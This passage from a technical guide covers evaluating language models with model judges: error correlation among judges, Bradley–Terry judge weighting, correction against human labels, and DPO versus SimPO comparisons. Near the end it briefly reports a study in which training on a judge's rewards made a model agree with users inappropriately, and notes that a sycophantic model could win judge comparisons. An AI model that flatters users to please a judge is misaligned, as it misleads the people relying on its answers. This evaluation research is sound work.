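Verga and colleagues' tables list each panel member separately, and the panel narrowly beat the best member in most columns, although Kohli writes that they compared it with the average judge. The members' similar quality probably helped. Their kappas on Natural Questions ranged only from 0.726 to 0.749, so giving them equal votes did little harm. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was 6.5 points more accurate on SNLI than the full panel, and that advantage was lost because the eight other members had equal votes.

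The best judge varies by task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. An evaluator without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel is good protection against picking a poor one. But an evaluator who has already found a clearly better judge may lose accuracy by adding others.

### From errors on items to errors in a ranking

Kohli's figure of about two applies to errors on single items, and the figure for model rankings may be quite different. Even errors that all the judges share don't affect a ranking if they help each candidate equally often.

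A ranking is affected by how strongly the judges' biases for or against particular candidates correlate. An evaluator can estimate this by subtracting the human win rate from each judge's win rate for every pair of candidates, then correlating one judge's differences with another's across all pairs. The result could be higher or lower than 0.391, because averaging over prompts removes noise specific to each judge, and the biases that remain may be mostly shared or mostly separate.

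Kohli's sample also contained equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was 2.67 out of nine. It was just as low on RewardBench, which is closer to a comparison of models, but Kohli did not rank any candidates.

Judges can disagree about individual answers and still produce the same ranking. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave different scores to individual answers but ranked all seven tested settings identically. Such agreement would be weak evidence that the ranking is correct if the judges shared a bias towards one setting.

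### Accurate judges share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the measurement with newer judges. The strong panel in the table is GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The open panel is five small open models, each run with two prompts, and the mixed panel combines those five models with six frontier judges. All three panels judged the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

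| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| 3 strong judges | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| 11 mixed judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The open panel has a far higher effective number of independent judges than the strong panel but is far less accurate. Counting tied votes as errors lowers the open panel's score, but only 13% of the pairs were ties. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random error, so it is a poor guide to choosing a panel.

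The effective number can even rise as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on pairs where the judges with the strongest position bias largely backed the same answer. The majority was then wrong on at least 98.8% of the reversed pairs. As these pairs grew to 20% of the data, the majority made more errors, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

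Shared errors also distort significance tests that treat each judge's vote as an independent observation. In the worst category of prompts, such a test showed a significant difference between systems in 28% of samples where a test on whole prompts did not. The bootstrap described earlier avoids this mistake if it keeps all the judges' verdicts together for each prompt it draws.

Hossain and colleagues then tried giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to err together. In 11 tests on factual claims and code, no such method met their criteria for improving on a plain majority vote. Kohli also found that weighting judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

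### Estimating reliability without labels

Equal votes are a poor choice when some judges are close to guessing. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a number γ for each judge. If candidates A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(a − b)))

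With a strength gap of 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the stronger candidate 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. At γ = 0, the judge picks each candidate 50% of the time. The procedure estimates the strengths and γ values that together best fit all the verdicts. To fix the scale, it sets the sum of the strengths to zero and the product of the γ values to one. Judges whose verdicts closely follow the common order get a high γ, so their verdicts count for more.

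The researchers fitted the model to verdicts from 20 judges on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. The fitted strengths correlated strongly with the dataset's own ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. On older Chatbot Arena data, with 10 judges and 20 candidates, the model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The sums of squared rank differences were 6 and 40 respectively, by the formula for rho given earlier.

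GPT-4 moved from third place to first, which matches the human ranking. The evidence for first place is weak, though, because its estimated strength was 0.728 and second-place Claude-v1's was 0.725.

The gain should be largest when a panel mixes good and bad judges. In a test with six weak judges and two strong ones, the new model raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But that reference came from the same model fitted to all the judges' data, so the test shows that the model can recover its own ranking from fewer judges, not that the ranking is correct.

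Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how sharply a judge follows the common order, not whether it is right. Suppose six judges reward long answers and three reward correct ones. If the two standards lead to opposite orders, the common order will follow the six, and the other three will get a γ near zero. The fitted ranking may then be worse than one from an equal vote. The statistical model also assumes independent errors, and a single γ cannot represent a judge that is accurate except when judging models related to it.

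### Learning how to combine scores

An evaluator who has labels can instead train a small model to predict the human score from the judges' scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Their ten judges were ten sets of instructions, each covering one quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The target scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

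The measure of success, R², is the share of variation in the target scores that a method explains.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best linear rescaling | 0.544 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

More than half of the improvement over the plain average came from rescaling, which cannot change the order of answers, so the gain relevant to ranking is closer to 0.03 than 0.08. The learned system has a practical advantage when a judge's scale drifts. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scores in several ways, the plain average lost up to 40% of its R², while the learned systems stayed fairly stable. Because the labels were simulated, the study shows only that the method can learn a consistent set of preferences, not that people hold them.

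### Treating the consensus as the target

Without labels, some methods use the judges' average opinion as a substitute for the truth. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do so in *UDA* (unsupervised debiasing alignment). Ten models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judged one another's answers. Ratings followed the Elo system from chess, in which a model's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and changes more when the result is surprising. A small neural network adjusts each change based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. It is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

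The researchers then applied the trained network to 100 new prompts with human labels.

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge, unadjusted | 194 | 0.651 |
| Each judge, with UDA | 71 | 0.812 |
| Each judge, with UDA but without comparison to the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.510 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | – | 0.89 |

The plain average beat the adjusted judges, so an evaluator who has all ten judges' verdicts does better to average them. The version in the third row made the judges agree most with each other but less with people, which Zhang and colleagues call a false consensus. Agreement among judges is therefore not a reliable measure of success.

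The method cannot remove a bias that most judges share because, in the researchers' simplified model, it leaves the average bias unchanged. A judge with bias ε moves to αε + (1 − α)m, where m is the average bias of all the judges and α lies between 0 and 1. The average of the new biases is then αm + (1 − α)m = m.

*Decentralized Arena*, by Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), extends the idea by having all 66 candidates judge one another. Each new model enters the ranking through a binary search. Judges compare it with the model in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on, and finally with its closest neighbours. Judges with higher ratings get more weight.

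The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.935 for AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues credit the number of judges, because the correlation was only 0.957 when they ranked 15 models with fewer judges. But AlpacaEval's correlation also rose as the list grew, from 0.921 to 0.935, even though it used one judge throughout. A longer list with wider gaps in quality is easier to rank, as explained earlier.

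Two features of the design favor consensus. The system selects questions whose rankings correlate best with the average ranking, which discards questions on which models have unusual strengths. It also relies on strong candidates being good judges, but in Han and Kim's data Claude Haiku matched voters better than the larger Claude Opus did. In addition, a company with many models on the list has many votes.

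### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Agreement among judges is some evidence that their verdict is right. In Kohli's MNLI data, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were.

Other studies found the same overlap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language model judges repeated the wrong answer in 73 of 84 confident errors by a cheaper decision model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at models answering hard science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as often as chance would predict. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer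 keys, which would make shared correct answers look like shared errors.

Running one judge repeatedly gives even weaker evidence. In Ding's test of question answering, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The rate for judging may differ, but a judge with a fixed bias will also repeat that bias across runs.

Many evaluators nevertheless report agreement as evidence of quality. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The Gemini and Claude judges disagree on 22% of items, and the paper concludes that the three judges are not redundant. This disagreement is a fair reason to keep a third judge, but it doesn't show that the judges err independently when they agree.

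Agreement is more useful for deciding which items people should review. Items on which judges split deserve human attention first, and reviewing a random sample of unanimous items shows how often the whole panel is wrong. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly proposes checking a panel's riskiest approvals against source documents.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Judges can disagree for four main reasons, and each leaves a different pattern.

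| Cause | Where judges disagree | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Between candidates of nearly equal quality | Each judge disagrees with its own reruns about as often as with other judges |
| An unreliable judge | One judge differs from the rest on most candidates | That judge also follows answer order, contradicts itself or fails on easy pairs |
| Favour for related models | Only on candidates linked to a judge | Unrelated judges agree with one another about those candidates |
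| Different criteria | On candidates that share a trait, such as long answers | The disagreement disappears when the answers are matched on that trait |

Rerunning the judges comes first, because noise can produce any of the other patterns. If noise explains the disagreement, the remedy is to add prompts or report a tie.

The judge-by-candidate interactions help to separate the remaining causes. Suppose four judges score four candidates and agree perfectly, except that judge 1 adds 8 points to candidate A, a related model. After subtracting each judge's and each candidate's average, the interaction is +4.5 for judge 1 with A, −1.5 in the rest of that row and column, and +0.5 everywhere else, so one large value stands out. If judges 1 and 2 instead reward length and judges 3 and 4 reward brevity, the values form blocks, with judges 1 and 2 having positive values for every long-winded candidate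 and negative values for every concise one.

A dissenting judge that gives stable verdicts and gets easy pairs right may be applying a better standard than the majority, and only outside evidence can settle that. Dropping it just because it disagrees would manually reproduce UDA's false consensus. When Han and Kim required a second judge to agree, the rule corrected a poor first judge but discarded most of a good first judge's correct conclusions.

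One way to test whether judges apply different criteria is to ask them all to rate only correctness. This may not isolate correctness, though, because Feuer and colleagues found that judges' scores for separate criteria were almost interchangeable. Comparing answers of similar length and format, or checking correctness with a program, gives a cleaner test.

### When one ranking is the wrong output

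If judges or users value different things, better aggregation can't recover a single true order, because there isn't one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which a single ranking hides the preferences of a large minority. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Each model then beats every model after it in the alphabet by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f.

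The researchers construct a second population with the same pairwise results, in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. A user in the second population who tries the top three models will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the first will find only the three models they like least. No method that uses only the overall pairwise results can tell the two populations apart.

To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k and every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all of the top k. The order a, b, c fails at k = 3 because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33%. Putting f third satisfies the condition at k = 3.

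They tested the idea in a simulation based on Chatbot Arena data, with 20 models and a separate group of users for each of 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability in the top four and top five when users within a group had similar tastes, but not when their tastes varied widely. Two methods designed for local stability satisfied it in every case. These methods need several comparisons from each user, chosen as the votes come in, so they don't work on old records of single votes. The groups were also an assumption, since the data don't show which users share a complete ranking.

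The simplest alternative is to publish a separate ranking for each criterion on which the order changes, such as correctness and presentation. Combining these rankings then requires an explicit decision about how much each criterion should count. The split among language model judges is a poor basis for that decision, because judges are not a sample of users. On DSArena, for example, users chose a more correct report over one with better figures far less often than the judges did.

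## Checking a judge-based ranking against human labels

Human labels on some of the same items can show which judge to trust when judges disagree, and can reveal mistakes the judges share. A few hundred labels are often enough to choose a judge for a task, but ranking two closely matched models usually takes more.

Collecting more judge verdicts cannot replace human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for methods that add a term for the judge's preferences to a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer to a terse one 73% of the time. The elaborate answer may be one unit stronger, or the answers may be equally good and the judge may add one unit for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so the corrected ranking depends on which one the analyst assumes. Trusted labels can test that assumption. With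 ten or more labels, the paper's check approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions, although this established only that its true error rate was no higher than 6%.

### A good judge on one benchmark can be a poor one on another

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three labelled benchmarks. MT-Bench labels show which answer experts preferred, JudgeBench labels show which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench labels show which of two answers the benchmark's creators marked as better. The table gives each judge's rank by Cohen's kappa, with the kappa in brackets.

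| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.511) | 2 (0.841) | 1 (0.898) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0.465) | 20 (0.283) | 17 (0.769) |
| GPT-4o | 8 (0.451) | 18 (0.309) | 18 (0.745) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 (0.435) | 7 (0.653) | 6 (0.873) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 (0.430) | 5 (0.715) | 10 (0.834) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14, but the table of ranks shows 15.) Some of the changes in rank mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and neighbouring judges are almost tied. Llama's fall is more serious, because scores on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875 and Llama is near the bottom, which shows that a judge can predict people's preferences fairly well and still be bad at recognising correct answers.

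Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, 38.6 points on average, to kappa's correction for chance, but their raw figure also leaves out ties, as noted earlier. With three labels and a chance agreement of 1/3, the average kappa of 0.444 implies

agreement with ties included = 1/3 + 0.444 × 2/3 = 63%

Average raw agreement without ties was 83%. Leaving out ties therefore accounts for about 20 points of the gap, and chance correction for about 18.5. If judges rarely declare ties, chance agreement would be closer to 0.4, and leaving out ties would account for about 16 points and chance correction for about 22. The 20-point estimate fits the original MT-Bench results, where GPT-4's agreement with experts fell by 19 points when Zheng and colleagues included ties.

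A judge that gives repeatable verdicts still needs to be checked against human labels. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 between runs, but it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, showing answers in both orders, running each judge at least three times and using at least two benchmarks, one for preference and one for correctness. They turned off or limited reasoning in the models that reason by default, so their ranks may not apply to judges that reason before giving a verdict.

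Averages over a whole benchmark can also hide a bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any judge, including GPT-4o-mini (0.010). Yet when Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it chose the more elaborate one every time. Judges penalised obvious padding, so length is a poor measure of this bias.

### Drawing the labelled sample

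An evaluator should label some items drawn at random and some on which the judges disagree. The labels on the random items show how accurate each judge is and how people rank the candidates. The labels on the disputed items show which judge to trust, and reading those items often shows why the judges differ.

Disagreements are the most efficient way to compare two judges. If both pick the same winner, both are right or both are wrong, so only the other pairs separate their accuracy:

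difference in accuracy = share of disagreements × (share where people side with judge 1 − share where they side with judge 2)

Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, and human labels agree with judge 1 on 65% of those. Judge 1 is then 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 6 percentage points more accurate. With labels for 200 random pairs, the 95% interval for this difference would be about ±6.1 points, but it would narrow to about ±2.6 points if all 200 labels were for pairs on which the judges disagree.

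But the items on which judges disagree cannot show whether the two accuracies are 90% and 84% or 70% and 64%. They also leave out errors that all the judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the share of items that all four judges got wrong was 17% to 32% in every dataset with graded scales except one, where it was 64%. If all four give an item the same wrong grade, only labeling a random sample of items can reveal the error.

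Any overall accuracy figure needs to weight pairs where the judges agree and pairs where they disagree by their share of all pairs. If the judges agree on 80% of pairs, and judge 1 is right on 85% of those and 65% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 81%. Pooling 100 labels of each kind without weights would give 75%.

*Metric Match* (2026) uses model-generated labels to pick a representative subset of items for people to label. Compared with random selection, this reduced the error in estimates of a judge's reliability by 18.7% on average and cut the number of human labels needed for a given error by 32.5%. The method does not choose between judges.

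It helps to have two people label some items independently, because their agreement shows how hard the task is. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold or abandon a position under pressure, compared its judge with human labels on 152 items. Two people labelled 30 of these. Kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and people, which the paper takes as a sign that ambiguous items caused most of the errors. That may be right, but with 30 items the margin of error on each kappa is roughly ±0.3.

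Comparisons with human agreement can also unfairly favour the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, scoring judges against a pooled label often makes them appear to match or beat people. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people agree with each other on 68% of items. The majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74%. The judge looks better than the people although it is equally accurate. A fair baseline is how often a fourth person agrees with the same majority.

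Evaluators should collect human labels mainly for the models whose order is in doubt. They can then compare each model's win rate under the human labels with its win rate under the judge on the same items.

### Correcting the scores for the judge's errors

With labelled answers, an evaluator can also estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Then

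true share of good answers = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example below, the judge is right on 80% of A's good answers and 80% of its bad ones. For B, it is right on 90% of the good answers but only 70% of the bad ones.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 60% | 55% |
| Observed pass rate | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% | 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 63% |
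| Corrected with the candidate's own error rates | (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 60% | (0.63 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 55% |
| Corrected with average error rates | (0.56 − 0.25) / 0.6 = 52% | (0.63 − 0.25) / 0.6 = 63% |

The judge puts B ahead by 7 points because it is more lenient towards B. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model restores the true order, while using the average error rates for both widens B's lead. For any judge that does better than chance, a shared correction applies the same increasing linear function to every score, so it can never change the order.

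In practice, judges' error rates differ between candidates, and family preference is only one cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate the accuracy of stronger ones. It advises calibrating each judge separately for each model it evaluates. Error rates can also vary with the kind of answer, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the approach to account for this.

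Lee and colleagues tested whether the correction recovers the human ranking of six older models on Chatbot Arena. They split the human-labelled comparisons at random 100 times, each time using 10% to estimate error rates and the rest to rank the models.

| Judge | Exact human order, uncorrected | Exact human order, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% of splits | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
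| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of labels for error rates | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges that usually got the order wrong. GPT-4.1 already got the order mostly right, and when its error rates were estimated from few labels, the noise they added outweighed the bias they removed. With more labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too.

The size of that noise follows from the variance of the corrected score. If the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers, θ is the true share of good answers, and people have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad answers, then

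variance = [θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The denominator shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, including Claude Opus 4.6, reached the required accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, where the judging was easier.

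Scales with more grades need more human labels. A pass-or-fail judge has two error rates per candidate, while a judge with five grades has 20, one for each way of mistaking one grade for another. Some of the grades on a scale may also add little information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 formed only three distinct groups when compared with human scores.

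### How many labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered estimation is another way to combine a few labels with many verdicts. It takes the judge's average and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled items:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled items + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled items

Suppose a judge gives A a 62% win rate over B on 5,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, drawn at random, people prefer A 55% of the time and the judge prefers A 60% of the time. The corrected estimate of A's win rate among people is 62 + (55 − 60) = 57%. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the labelled prompts, the 95% interval for this estimate is ±7.0 points, which is no better than the ±6.9 points from using the 200 human labels alone.

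The remedy is to average this estimate with the plain human result, giving the judge more weight the better its verdicts track the labels. In the example, the best weight is about one half, which gives an estimate of 56% ± 6.0 points, about as precise as 260 human labels alone. The judge's 5,000 verdicts alone would have given 62% ± 1.3 points, a clear win for A that the human labels do not quite support.

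Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any such method can save. They proved that, for right-or-wrong labels on randomly drawn items, no unbiased method can beat the weighted version above. If ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, a judge multiplies the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The paper's main result is that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the candidate model answers correctly. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed, however many verdicts the evaluator collects.

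If 90% of a candidate's answers are right, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information. A judge with the same accuracy that errs only by rejecting good answers is more useful, with a ρ² of 0.44. Even then, combining its verdicts with 1,000 human labels gives only as precise an estimate as 1,800 human labels alone.

The table compares the methods on candidates A and B from the correction example, whose true shares are 60% and 55%. It shows how many random labels per candidate each method would need to estimate the difference between those shares to within ±5 points, given unlimited verdicts and a separate sample for each candidate.

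| Method | Labels per candidate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 750 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1,300 |
| Prediction-powered estimation, best weight | 475 |

The correction does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the candidate. But the labels can come from a different set of answers, with a different share of good ones, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered estimation became biased in that situation.

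On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two in almost every case, and often by far less. The main exception was strong models judging the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The limit rises as the judge improves, reaching a factor of four when the judge makes half as many errors as the candidate. A judge can save far more labels when judging is much easier than answering, for example when it only has to check a solution.

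Dorner and colleagues also calculated how far apart two candidates must be before high agreement guarantees their order. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of items can overrate one candidate by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further information, only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees the order. They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Candidate X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Y gets them right plus 10 more. Marked against the judge's answers, X scores 95 and Y scores 90, because every question that a candidate gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error.

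### AutoEval and new models on Arena

A leaderboard built on human votes can't score a new model right away, because votes take days to accumulate. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which publishes a provisional score when a model is released. The system samples real prompts and answers from the website, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer. It treats these estimates as votes and combines them with the human votes on other models. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

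To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation with the eventual human scores was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons, AutoEval identified the better model more than 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. This is a strong result because a 10-point lead on the usual Arena scale means winning only about 51.4% of votes.

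Like prediction-powered estimation, AutoEval uses human labels to make automated verdicts trustworthy, but its first score for a new model uses no human labels of that model's answers. If the reward model overrates the new model's style, nothing corrects the error until people vote. The test on later models suggests that such errors have been small so far.

### Finding the verdicts that people should check

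Evaluators can also estimate which individual verdicts are likely to be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) give each verdict from a panel of judges a risk score without using labels. The score rises when the panel is close to evenly split, when a judge's confidence does not match what the other judges' verdicts predict, and when verdicts change with the answer order or the instructions.

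| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Error rate in the lower-risk half |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% |

The scores clearly separate safer verdicts from riskier ones, although simpler measures of the panel's uncertainty perform within a few points of them. On Chatbot Arena, about one in five of the verdicts scored as safer still differed from the human vote.

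An evaluator should send risky items to people for labeling rather than drop them. As Dorner and colleagues point out, discarding uncertain verdicts introduces a new bias if such verdicts are more common for some candidates than for others. For example, a model that writes unusual answers might have most of its best ones discarded. Labels on items chosen by risk also need to be weighted, as labels on disagreements do, before they count towards a win rate.

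### What human votes measure

All these methods pull a judge's results towards the labels, so any faults in the labels carry over to the corrected ranking. Noise is the less serious fault, because random errors pull win rates towards 50% but do not reverse them. Noise also limits how often a judge can agree with the labels. The MT-Bench experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 89% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with them on only about 89% of items. GPT-4's 85% agreement should therefore be compared with 89%, not 100%.

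Shared tastes, such as DSArena users' preference for reports with better figures, are a more serious problem because they can reverse a ranking, and collecting more votes does not remove their effect. Arena lists other problems with its votes: users' expectations change over time, a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, and a vote at the end of a long conversation may reflect something much earlier. In July 2026 the company added a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference.

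The right reference depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that users prefer model A, votes from those users are the best evidence, and their taste for presentation is part of that preference. If the claim is that A is more often correct, an answer key or a program that runs the code is better than a vote and avoids most of the labelling cost. For tasks such as medical advice or business strategy, where no key exists and ordinary users cannot spot the errors, the labels should come from experts.

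Expert labels are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, notes that a different group would produce somewhat different numbers. Once the organisers lose access to the original experts, adding newer models would mean running the whole study again. Crowdworkers are easier to find, but Dorner and colleagues' limit on language model judges also applies to them. If the majority of crowdworkers is less accurate than the candidate, their labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.

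## Comparing alignment methods so that the result survives a new judge

Researchers who propose an alignment method usually train one copy of a model with it and another copy with an established method such as DPO, then have a language model judge compare the answers. These comparisons are especially sensitive to the choice of judge because the two copies usually score within a few points of each other, and training may have taught one of them to write in a style that the judge favours.

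### Small gaps with many possible causes

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced the method of that name and compared it with DPO and seven other methods. When applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had chat training, SimPO scored 33.8% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 32.6%. The researchers note that methods differ less when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good.

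Other training choices can matter more than the method. In these experiments, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and the worst as a training pair. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.3% to 48.2%. This 7.9-point gain is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO with either reward model (4.4 and 5.5 points).

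Tuning also affects the comparison. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO at several values of β, which controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The length-controlled win rate was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 10.4% at 0.05 and 8.7% at 0.1. Their SimPO model scored 19.7%, so its lead over DPO could be 0.5 points or 11 points, depending on DPO's β.

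Trying many settings and keeping the best also inflates a score, because the best result is partly luck. A full search of the ranges that Meng and colleagues list would take 12 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO. Suppose all the settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, roughly what the paper reports for AlpacaEval. The best score would then be too high by an average of 2.3 points for DPO and 3.1 for SimPO, so SimPO would gain 0.8 points just from trying more settings. The real effect should be smaller, since all settings are tested on the same prompts.

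Choosing settings by a judge's win rate also fits the model to that judge's preferences. Meng and colleagues documented the downside after users complained that the released SimPO models had become worse at other tasks. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
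|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, lowest rate | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, middle rate | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, highest rate | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The version that the judge scored highest lost 21 points in maths, which a comparison reporting only AlpacaEval scores would not have shown. Gemma-2-9B showed no such trade-off, so SimPO does not always cause one.

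The effect is more direct when a judge supplies the training reward. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small Llama model on rewards from a judge whose scoring rules either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Stressing those values made the model agree with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. They had picked values likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. If the judge in the final evaluation also rewards agreement, the more sycophantic model could win.

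### DPO and SimPO on two benchmarks

*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks rank the methods differently, even though GPT-4 Turbo is the standard judge for both.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: DPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO (95% interval) | Arena-Hard: SimPO (95% interval) |
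|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2% | 42.1% | 34.1% (31.5–35.9) | 32.8% (30.5–34.9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8% | 73.7% | 60.7% (58.3–63.3) | 59.0% (56.7–61.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 22.0% | 29.7% | 14.8% (13.1–16.4) | 21.5% (19.8–23.6) |

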